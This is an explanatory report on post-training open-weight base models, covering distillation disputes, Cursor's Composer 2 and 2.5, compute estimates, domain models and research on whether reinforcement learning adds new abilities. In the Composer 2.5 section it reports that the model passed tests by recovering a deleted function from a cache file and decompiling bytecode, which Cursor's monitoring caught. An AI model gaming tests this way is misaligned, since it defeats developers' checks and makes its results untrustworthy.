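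American developers allege that some Chinese companies have broken those terms. OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek and others had been distilling its models without permission, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic claims that such companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models and are therefore poor evidence that export controls don't work. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September, as reported by Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Liu records no reply from the three companies to CNN's request for comment, and notes that DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI. DeepSeek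 had earlier denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but that denial covers only V3's pretraining data. When American claims about Kimi K3 circulated in July, researchers said there was no evidence for them, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. The number of exchanges does not show how much of the material went into a released model or what it added. The dispute affects any conclusion about open bases, because Cursor's Composer 2 and Harvey's legal model both start from Moonshot's weights. If the allegations are true, some of what Cursor and Harvey inherited may have come from closed American models, and their results would overstate what open pretraining and a borrower's own post-training can achieve without those models.

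## Continued pretraining and domain data

Reinforcement learning and distillation mostly draw on what a base model already knows, so neither is a good way to teach it facts missing from its pretraining text, such as the functions of a software library released later. Continued pretraining can teach such facts because it applies the same next-token training to new text. The best-documented commercial example is Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and released in March 2026. On Cursor's own test, it came close to the best closed models of the time. But Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the open base.

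### What new text adds

Suppose a new library has a function whose name is five tokens long, and the base model gives each correct token a probability of 5%. The model would write the whole name correctly in 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million, of its attempts. With groups of 16 rollouts, reinforcement learning would need 200,000 groups, on average, to get one rollout with the correct name. Continued pretraining on the library's documentation directly raises the probability of all five tokens, and its training signal is strongest for the tokens the model gave the lowest probability.

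In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit of information per rollout, and a coding rollout may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Text gives far more information, but continued pretraining only teaches a model to predict what is in the text, including the bugs, while reinforcement learning rewards code that works.

Meta's Code Llama shows how much continued pretraining can do without reinforcement learning. In *Code Llama* (2023), Baptiste Rozière and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on 500 billion more tokens of mostly code, a quarter of the amount used in the original pretraining. The 34-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, rose from 22.6% to 48.8%.

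### Limiting what the model forgets

Training on code changes weights that the model also uses for everything else, so a model trained only on code gets worse at other work. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix in some general text, so that training minimises

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{domain}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{general}}$$

where λ is the share of general text. A larger λ protects more of the old ability but leaves less compute for the new material.

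Adam Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much general text is enough in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). They trained small models on one large dataset and then on another, mixing in some data from the first. A mix with 5% old data was enough when both datasets were English, and they used 25% when the second was German. They also raised the learning rate again and then lowered it. The resulting models did about as well as models trained from scratch on both datasets.

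Ibrahim and colleagues had the original data to replay. A developer who downloads open weights usually doesn't, and has to substitute public text that may not resemble it. Code Llama's training mix included 7% ordinary text and 8% text about code. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its mix only as large and dominated by code. It reports only coding benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how much other ability the model lost. That loss may hardly matter to a company that sells a coding tool.

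### Why Cursor chose Kimi K2.5

Before training, Cursor compared the open models Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 from Z.ai, and DeepSeek V3.2. It used three tests of its own and ran some closed models on two of them for comparison.

| Model | FreshBench, correct answers | State tracking, average error | Total loss on Cursor's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
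| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 92.5% | 103 | not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 88.9% | 65 | not measured |

FreshBench tests knowledge of software. Cursor looked for moments when earlier Composer models had to read a library's source code or search the web to finish a task, and turned what the models looked up into questions. In the state tracking test, a model must reproduce a file after a long series of edits, and the error is the number of characters by which its answer differs from the correct file. The last column is the sum of −log p over Cursor's private code, which the candidates are unlikely to have seen in pretraining. Unlike an average per token, a sum over the same files allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

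DeepSeek V3.2 did best of the three on two of the tests. Cursor still chose Kimi K2.5 because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on Cursor's infrastructure. K2.5 also has slightly fewer active parameters than DeepSeek's V3 models.

Cursor ignored scores on agentic coding benchmarks, in which a model edits files and runs commands over many steps. It found them less useful for predicting the final result, because reinforcement learning can change those abilities drastically. GLM-5 would have looked like the better choice on these benchmarks. It scored 42.7 to K2.5's 36.0 on CursorBench, Cursor's main coding test, and also led on both public benchmarks. Finding out whether Cursor was right would take a full training run on each candidate.

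Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi, but users worked out the connection within about a day. Moonshot then confirmed it in a post, reproduced in Willison (2026), that described Cursor's use of K2.5 as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot's public release of K2.5 is already post-trained, so if Cursor started from that version, Composer 2 inherited some of Moonshot's post-training as well as its pretraining.

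### Three phases, and a test on a smaller model

Cursor divided its continued pretraining into three phases. The first used most of the compute and trained on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. A shorter second phase extended the maximum length to 256,000 tokens, which an agent needs when it works across many files. The last was a short round of supervised fine-tuning on selected coding tasks, which many developers would count as post-training.

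During the run, the loss on Cursor's own code fell in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. Each doubling of compute therefore lowered the loss by about the same amount, so each further reduction of that size took twice as much additional compute as the one before.

Cursor also trained extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model runs faster because it can check these predictions together instead of generating the tokens one at a time. The extra layers start from random weights, so downloading the base model saved Cursor no compute on them, but Cursor sped up their training by having them match the main model's predictions.

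A lower loss is useful only if it leads to a better agent, so Cursor tested whether it does, using Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba with about 3 billion active parameters. Cursor continued the model's pretraining at three levels of compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, then gave the three resulting models the same small round of fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning run. The models with lower loss after fine-tuning earned higher rewards after the same number of reinforcement learning steps.

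This is good evidence that continued pretraining helped, at least for this small model. But three data points are too few to show much about the shape of the relationship. The experiment also measured rewards after a fixed number of steps, so it did not compare continued pretraining with using the same compute for more reinforcement learning, which is the choice a developer with few chips faces.

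### Reinforcement learning inside the product

Cursor then trained the model by reinforcement learning in its own harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. The harness lets Composer read and edit files, run commands, and search the codebase and the web. Cursor rewards code that is correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice. It never trains on the same task twice.

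The algorithm is close to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so can give a trivial difference in reward as much weight as the difference between success and failure. Suppose eight rollouts all solve a task, and four of them earn an extra 0.01 for style. The standard deviation is 0.005, so ordinary GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, just as it would if four had solved the task and four had failed. Without the division, the advantages are only ±0.005.

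Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort, which depends on tokens, tool calls and turns:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here x is the total effort, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty for a little more effort is the slope, (1 + kx)⁻ᵠ, which falls as x grows. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, extra effort is penalized a tenth as much at x = 99 as at the start. The model therefore learns to finish easy tasks quickly but can still work for a long time on hard ones. Cursor reports that this led the model to make several tool calls at once.

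When a long task exceeds the amount of text Composer can take in, the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so training favours summaries that kept the information needed later. Cursor found that this method produced fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than asking a model for a summary with a separate prompt.

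Some of the rewards exist only because Composer is a product. Cursor penalised the model for creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. When the model started putting long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the command line, Cursor added rewards to correct these behaviours.

### What doesn't come with the weights

Moonshot's weights gave Cursor a capable model, but Cursor still needed tasks to train it on and somewhere to run them. It built a platform that can run hundreds of thousands of separate virtual machines per cluster, each with a full development environment that can include a browser. It also kept a copy of its production systems running so that tools such as semantic search would work in training as they do for customers.

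This realism affects what the model learns. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that if the training environment is recognisably fake, a model can behave differently there, using tricks that earn a reward only in that environment. A developer who trained the same base model in a crude imitation of a user's computer could use the same amount of compute and get a worse agent.

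Cursor's users are another source of training material. The company's autocomplete model, Tab, is separate from Composer and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Cursor engineers Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training Tab on which suggestions users accept or reject. For Composer itself, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version before releasing it, in a cycle that takes about five hours. A rival could download Kimi K2.5 the same day as Cursor but would have to attract many programmers to get comparable data.

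The technical report does not compare Composer with a model trained without this data, so nobody outside Cursor can say how much the data improved its scores. Public code and synthetic tasks might have produced most of the gain without it.

### Composer 2 against its base

The next table compares Composer 2 with its base, the earlier Composer models and closed models of the time. Where there are two figures, Cursor measured the first and the model's developer reported the second. For Anthropic's models on Terminal-Bench, Cursor instead took the first figure from the benchmark's official leaderboard.

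| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher on CursorBench than its base model, K2.5. It outscored Opus 4.6 and scored 2.6 points below GPT-5.4, the best closed model in the comparison, so further training closed about nine-tenths of the gap between K2.5 and GPT-5.4.

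But Cursor designed CursorBench. The tasks come from its own engineers' sessions, and their instructions are much shorter and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The changes are also much larger. The median task changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. This makes the test more like ordinary programming. Because the code is private, the answers are unlikely to have leaked into anyone's pretraining data, but other people can't rerun the test. According to Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor used the test throughout training to guide the model, so Composer's developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, could tune their choices to it.

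Composer 2 looks less impressive on public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, it scored 8.6 points more than K2.5 in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 more than Moonshot's own figure for K2.5, a difference of about two of the test's 300 tasks. K2.5 lost 7.9 points when it moved from Moonshot's set-up to Cursor's, whereas Opus 4.6 lost only two in Cursor's. Most of Composer 2's 8.6-point gain therefore made up for K2.5's loss.

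Part of the 25-point gain on CursorBench could have the same cause. Composer 2 had practised with Cursor's tools over a long training run, while K2.5 was using them for the first time. Cursor's customers benefit from that practice, but it is not the same as better programming. Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, suggests that there was also a real improvement. Composer 2 scored 14.4 points more than K2.5 in Cursor's harness and still 10.9 more than Moonshot's figure. It was 4.8 points behind GPT-5.4 as Cursor measured it and 13.4 behind by OpenAI's measurement. (OpenAI's safety filters refused five of the tasks in Cursor's test, which Cursor counted as failures.)

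Composer 2 also gained when Cursor took the best of several attempts at each task, which bears on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

The earlier models hint at where the improvement came from. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company built Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold, using more compute on post-training than had gone into pretraining the base. The CursorBench score rose by 6.2 points. It rose by another 17.1 with Composer 2, for which Cursor changed the base, the continued pretraining and the reinforcement learning. The comparison can't separate the effects of these changes, but it suggests that more reinforcement learning on the old base was not enough.

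### Composer 2.5

In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. For continued pretraining, *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a different optimiser from the one in the Composer 2 report, so Cursor probably repeated that stage instead of building on Composer 2.

During reinforcement learning the model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor added harder tasks, including 25 times as many synthetic ones as before. For one kind of synthetic task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase while keeping the rest running. The model in training has to write the feature again, and the original tests check the result. This turns existing code into new problems without anyone having to write them by hand.

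The model also found ways to pass the tests without doing the intended work. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these cases with monitoring software. A developer who generates tasks in bulk has to budget for this kind of checking too, or some of the training compute will teach the model to cheat.

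Cursor also changed how the model learns from a single mistake in a long rollout. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the error barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates the model's token probabilities with the hint in place. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. Because the training targets come from the model itself, the method doesn't need a stronger model.

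| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 61.6 (default), 64.8 (maximum effort) | 59.2 (default), 64.3 (extra-high effort) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | not given | 63 | 67 (maximum effort) | 65 (extra-high effort) |

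Cursor published the first three rows, using the developers' own scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the public benchmarks. CursorBench had become harder since March, and Composer 2's score fell from 61.3 to 52.2 on the new version. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 on that version, 11 points higher, although the two models' headline scores differ by only 1.9 points. Composer 2.5 scores 56.1 on version 3.2.

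The last row comes from an independent test by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The company combined three coding benchmarks and ran each model in its own developer's tool. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third, four points behind Opus 4.7 and two behind GPT-5.5. It beat both when they ran at lower effort or in Cursor's tool. It cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. So in May 2026, a model built on an open base was close to the frontier on a coding test its developer did not control. Stronger closed models have come out since, and the 13-point gap to GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench shows that results depend on the task even within coding.

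### A quarter of the compute

When Composer 2's connection to Kimi became public, Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, wrote that only about a quarter of the compute used for the model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training (quoted in The Indian Express, 2026). By that estimate, Cursor's training used about three times as much compute as the base.

The estimate of the base's compute depends on whether it includes Kimi K2. Moonshot says on K2.5's download page that the 15 trillion tokens came on top of K2's base model, which supports the larger estimate of 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Cursor seems to count K2 too. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5* (2026) and BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* both describe a Cursor chart in which K2 accounts for 7.5% of the later model's compute, K2.5 for 7.5% and Cursor's own training for 85%. Neither site is an especially strong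 source, but the equal shares for K2 and K2.5 fit their token counts of 15.5 and 15 trillion.

The 85% figure comes from Cursor, whose product page attributes that share of Composer 2.5's compute to "additional training and RL". The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* repeats the figure without independent verification. Cursor has not published the FLOPs, chip-hours or token counts behind either statement.

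| | Base (FLOPs) | Cursor's share of the total | Cursor's own training (FLOPs) | Cost at DeepSeek's speed and rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, counting K2.5 alone | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | about 75% | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | $14 million |
| Composer 2, counting K2 and K2.5 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | about 75% | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | $28 million |
| Composer 2.5, counting K2 and K2.5 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 85% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $54 million |

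These figures assume that Cursor's compute shares refer to operations, which may be wrong. By the 6ND formula, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs would train a model of this size on about 92 trillion tokens, three times as many as Moonshot used for K2 and K2.5 together. That is an implausible amount of code, even with a very large number of rollouts. Cursor may have included the compute for generating rollouts, which the formula leaves out, or it may have compared chip time. If it compared chip time, the FLOP figures in the table are too high, because chips do fewer useful operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

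The dollar figures are less sensitive to this. If Cursor compared chip time, three times the base's chip time costs about three times as much. If it compared operations, that lower efficiency would make the cost higher than in the table. The prices are only a rough guide because they assume DeepSeek's H800s, while Cursor used newer chips.

Even the lowest estimate is about 50 times what DeepSeek reported for R1's reasoning training. The $28 million is about a fifth of what MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in a year, and it covers one model and excludes the experiments behind it. Cursor had raised $2.3 billion the year before. A start-up with a few million dollars therefore could not have copied the strongest near-frontier result on an open base.

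The subsidy was also small in proportion to Cursor's own compute. The ratio of total compute to the compute Cursor used itself was 1.33 for Composer 2 and 1.18 for Composer 2.5. It would be about 20 for someone repeating R1's training on V3's weights. Cursor saved perhaps $9.5 million by not pretraining the base, then spent several times that on its own training. It also avoided whatever experiments Moonshot needed to develop the base. By the time it announced Composer 2.5, Cursor was already training a larger model from scratch.

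On these figures, Cursor is also well over the EU's threshold for becoming the provider of a modified model, which is one third of the base model's training compute. Cursor used three times the base model's compute, or nine times the threshold. The guidelines are unclear about whether compute spent on rollouts counts, but Cursor would still reach the threshold if only a ninth of its compute did. The模型combined total, between 1.2 and 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, would also pass the threshold for presumed systemic risk if most of Cursor's share counts.

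### Chemistry and medicine

Coding suits this kind of training unusually well, because there is a great deal of text to train on and programs can check the answers. Programs can also check the answers to some chemistry problems. FutureHouse, an American non-profit, built its chemistry model ether0 from Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), Siddharth Narayanan, James Braza and colleagues describe fine-tuning the model on reasoning traces, then using reinforcement learning on about 640,000 problems drawn from experimental data. The problems covered 375 tasks, such as proposing a molecule with a given property or predicting the product of a reaction.

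ether0 did better at designing molecules than the closed frontier models and human experts that the researchers tested. They used no continued pretraining on chemistry, so a borrower can sometimes skip that stage. The model answers with chemical structures and is not a general assistant, and it has to beat only general-purpose models that nobody trained specially for these tasks. Cursor was competing in the field where OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate much of their own effort.

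Medical answers are harder to grade, because a good answer to a patient depends on asking the right questions and noticing danger signs. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a model of the same name that the Chinese company Baichuan built on Qwen2.5-32B. Baichuan continued the pretraining on two parts medical text, two parts general text and one part mathematical reasoning, a mix with much more general material than Code Llama's. For reinforcement learning, it built a simulated patient for the model to talk to and a second system that writes grading criteria for each conversation.

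Baichuan reported that its model, Baichuan-M2, scored 60.1 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI published with marking criteria written by doctors. OpenAI's o3 scored 59.8. On the hardest part of the test, Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7, ahead of o3's 31.6 but well behind the 46.2 of GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same month. So a 32-billion-parameter base with the right training could match a leading closed model from four months earlier, though not the newest one. Baichuan had also trained its model against criteria much like those in the test, which probably raised its score and makes the result weaker evidence of how the model would do with real patients.

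Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained it further in biology and cybersecurity to find out how dangerous someone with considerable skill and resources could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specially trained versions remained less capable in those fields than o3, a closed model released in April 2025. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss was slightly more capable in biology but not a substantial advance overall.

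OpenAI had far more chips and more experience with reinforcement learning than nearly any developer building on an open base model, so a shortage of either probably does not explain the remaining gap to o3. The base model may have been the limit. A longer effort might also have narrowed the gap further, since the study was a pre-release risk assessment and covered only one family of models.

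## What post-training can add to a base model

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss suggested that a base model can limit what further training achieves, even when the developer has plenty of chips. Researchers disagree about how firm that limit is. Some argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If so, a developer who borrows a base model can approach its limit but not exceed it. Others argue that training can also create abilities the base lacked. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support each side under different conditions.

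### Pass@1 and pass@k

Most benchmark scores are pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice, researchers generate n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that a random k of the n attempts would include a correct one:

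$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a test has four problems, and reinforcement learning could change the base model in three different ways.

| Chance of solving on one attempt | Base | More reliable | More reliable but narrower | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 40% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Problem 2 | 10% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Problem 3 | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Problem 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
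| **pass@1** | 13.0% | 40.5% | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| **pass@256** | 74.9% | 74.9% | 55.6% | 99.9% |

Pass@1 roughly triples in all three cases, so they look alike on an ordinary benchmark. But pass@256 stays the same in the first case, falls in the second and rises in the third. If pass@k at large k doesn't rise, training has mostly shifted probability among solutions the base model could already reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses the same test.

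A user who wants one answer benefits from all three changes. Pass@256 matters directly only when something, such as a test suite, can identify the right answer among the 256. Its main use here is to estimate how much training could improve the model.

### Where the curves cross

The strongest evidence for a ceiling on what post-training can add comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares how models perform on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, it uses Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks from school arithmetic to AIME 2024. It also tests DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model.

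The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two strong trained models, DAPO and Oat-Zero, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but eventually lost that lead too.

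The trained models solved few problems that their bases did not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base also solved. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, only one of which its starting model had not solved, while the starting model solved 23.

Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 competition problems for training and another 821 held out for testing.

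| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps produced about four-fifths of the gain in held-out pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. A developer with a small set of problems would have done well to stop early.

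Lucky guesses can inflate scores on this kind of test. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model that gives varied wrong answers could therefore look more capable than it is. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that seemed easy to guess and read the successful solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for five of the six problems they could judge, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small. The programming results are better evidence, because code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

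Even if the ceiling is real, these training runs stopped well short of it. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and each left the model's pass@1 on the held-out problems over 40 points below the base model's pass@256. The gap varied by little more than a point between algorithms.

Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 stayed well above its base at every k they tested, which suggests that the teacher's traces had added solutions the base could not reach. Hu and colleagues describe an analysis of models' internal workings that fits this. Fine-tuning and distillation made a group of new attention heads active in reasoning, while GRPO activated far fewer. (Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another.)

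### Longer training

One reply is that these runs were too short. Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. They started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepScaleR had also used. Nvidia's separate report on the resulting model, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes training on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Training took about 16,000 H100-hours, or $32,000 at $2 an hour.

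Over a long training run, GRPO's penalty for moving too far from the reference copy can dominate the training signal. Nvidia therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The gain on logic puzzles is the most interesting because a base model has probably seen far fewer of them than mathematics problems.

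In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, then checked which questions the ProRL models had gained or lost the ability to solve. They gave the second version of the ProRL model and its starting model the same 3,404 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. Both models solved 2,388 and neither solved 793. The ProRL model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175.

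Longer training added some solutions but lost more than three times as many. Of the 48 new solutions, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model even at the largest number of attempts in the comparison. On others, it led only because it was more reliable. In one graph-colouring task, ProRL was right on 96% of first attempts and the starting model on 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. In a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

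Some of the losses may only reflect lucky guesses by the starting model. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL's first version solved 83.3%. The gap is three problems, and 8,192 random guesses at an AIME problem would almost certainly include the right answer. But outside mathematics, where many answers are harder to guess, ProRL also lost more questions than it gained.

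Small groups of rollouts may explain part of the narrowing. Probabilities must add up to one, so when an update makes some correct answers more likely, it can take probability from other correct answers that the model didn't generate. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that this effect shrinks as the group grows. They took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and raised the group size from 16 to 512. Its mathematics scores began to rise again, while continued training with groups of 16 made them worse.

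Larger groups don't reduce the compute needed to find rare solutions. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 512 contains a success 40% of the time and a group of 16 only 1.6%, but the larger group takes 32 times as much compute to generate. Liu and colleagues report that large groups nearly doubled the speed at which their chips generated rollouts, which offsets some of that increase. Yue and colleagues had also tried increasing the group size from 8 rollouts to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

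### Composer 2's best-of-K scores

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* presents evidence from a commercial model against the ceiling. The average score and the best-of-K score (the best of K attempts at each task) both rose throughout reinforcement learning, on CursorBench and on a separate set of held-out tasks. Cursor concludes that the training increased the range of tasks Composer could solve and did not just make it more consistent.

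That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because best-of-K can rise without any new ability when K is fairly small. In the four-problem example, the model that only became more reliable goes from 42.5% to 53.7% with eight attempts, although its pass@256 doesn't change. To rule this out, Cursor would have to show that the rise continues at values of K where the starting model's score has levelled off. Some of the rise may also come from practice with Cursor's tools.

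Still, Cursor's result differs from that of Yue and colleagues, whose training run raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256. This may be because Cursor never trained on the same task twice, while Yue and colleagues trained repeatedly on 2,000 problems. Tasks with many steps may also leave more to learn than competition problems do.

### Combining skills the base already has

A model may have all the skills a problem needs without being able to combine them. Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) by teaching models individual functions but withholding problems that apply one function to the result of another. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the new ability carried over to other settings. The training seems to have done more than make an existing solution more likely.

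Nobody outside the publisher of an ordinary base model knows which skills its pretraining covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own model, with 100 million parameters. They pretrained it on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then applied GRPO with 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges (7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations). A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

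| Test problems | The model after pretraining | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solved nearly all within 128 attempts | pass@1 rose, but pass@128 did not at any training difficulty |
| 11–14 operations | Solved some within 128 attempts | pass@128 rose after training on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Solved almost none within 128 attempts | pass@128 rose after training on 11–14 operations |

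Pass@128 improved by as much as 42 points. The gain depended on training with problems just beyond the pretraining range, which the model could sometimes solve. Easier problems offered little new to learn, and the model rarely earned a reward on harder ones.

In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue changed the setting of the stories while keeping the arithmetic the same. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, the skills did transfer, even though the pretraining examples in that setting had only two operations each. A developer starting from an open base model might therefore not need one that already does the target job well, provided that pretraining covered the basics of the field.

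Dividing a fixed amount of compute between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning also did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than using it all for reinforcement learning. But the problems were artificial and the model was thousands of times smaller than Kimi K2.5, so the best division for a large coding model could be quite different. Cursor's test on a small Qwen model did not include this comparison.

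### Predicting the result before training

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tried to predict from the starting model whether reinforcement learning would work. The test used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Each problem required two to four steps and included both operations.

Qu fine-tuned three small models on different examples, then trained every version with the same 150 GRPO updates. The table shows pass@1 on new problems before and after GRPO, averaged over three training runs.

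| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined problems | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined problems | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined problems | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

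In the third row, all three models could perform each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the combined test problems in 64 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning, but Gemma did learn. Qu found in the training records that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these few successes were likely enough for learning to start.

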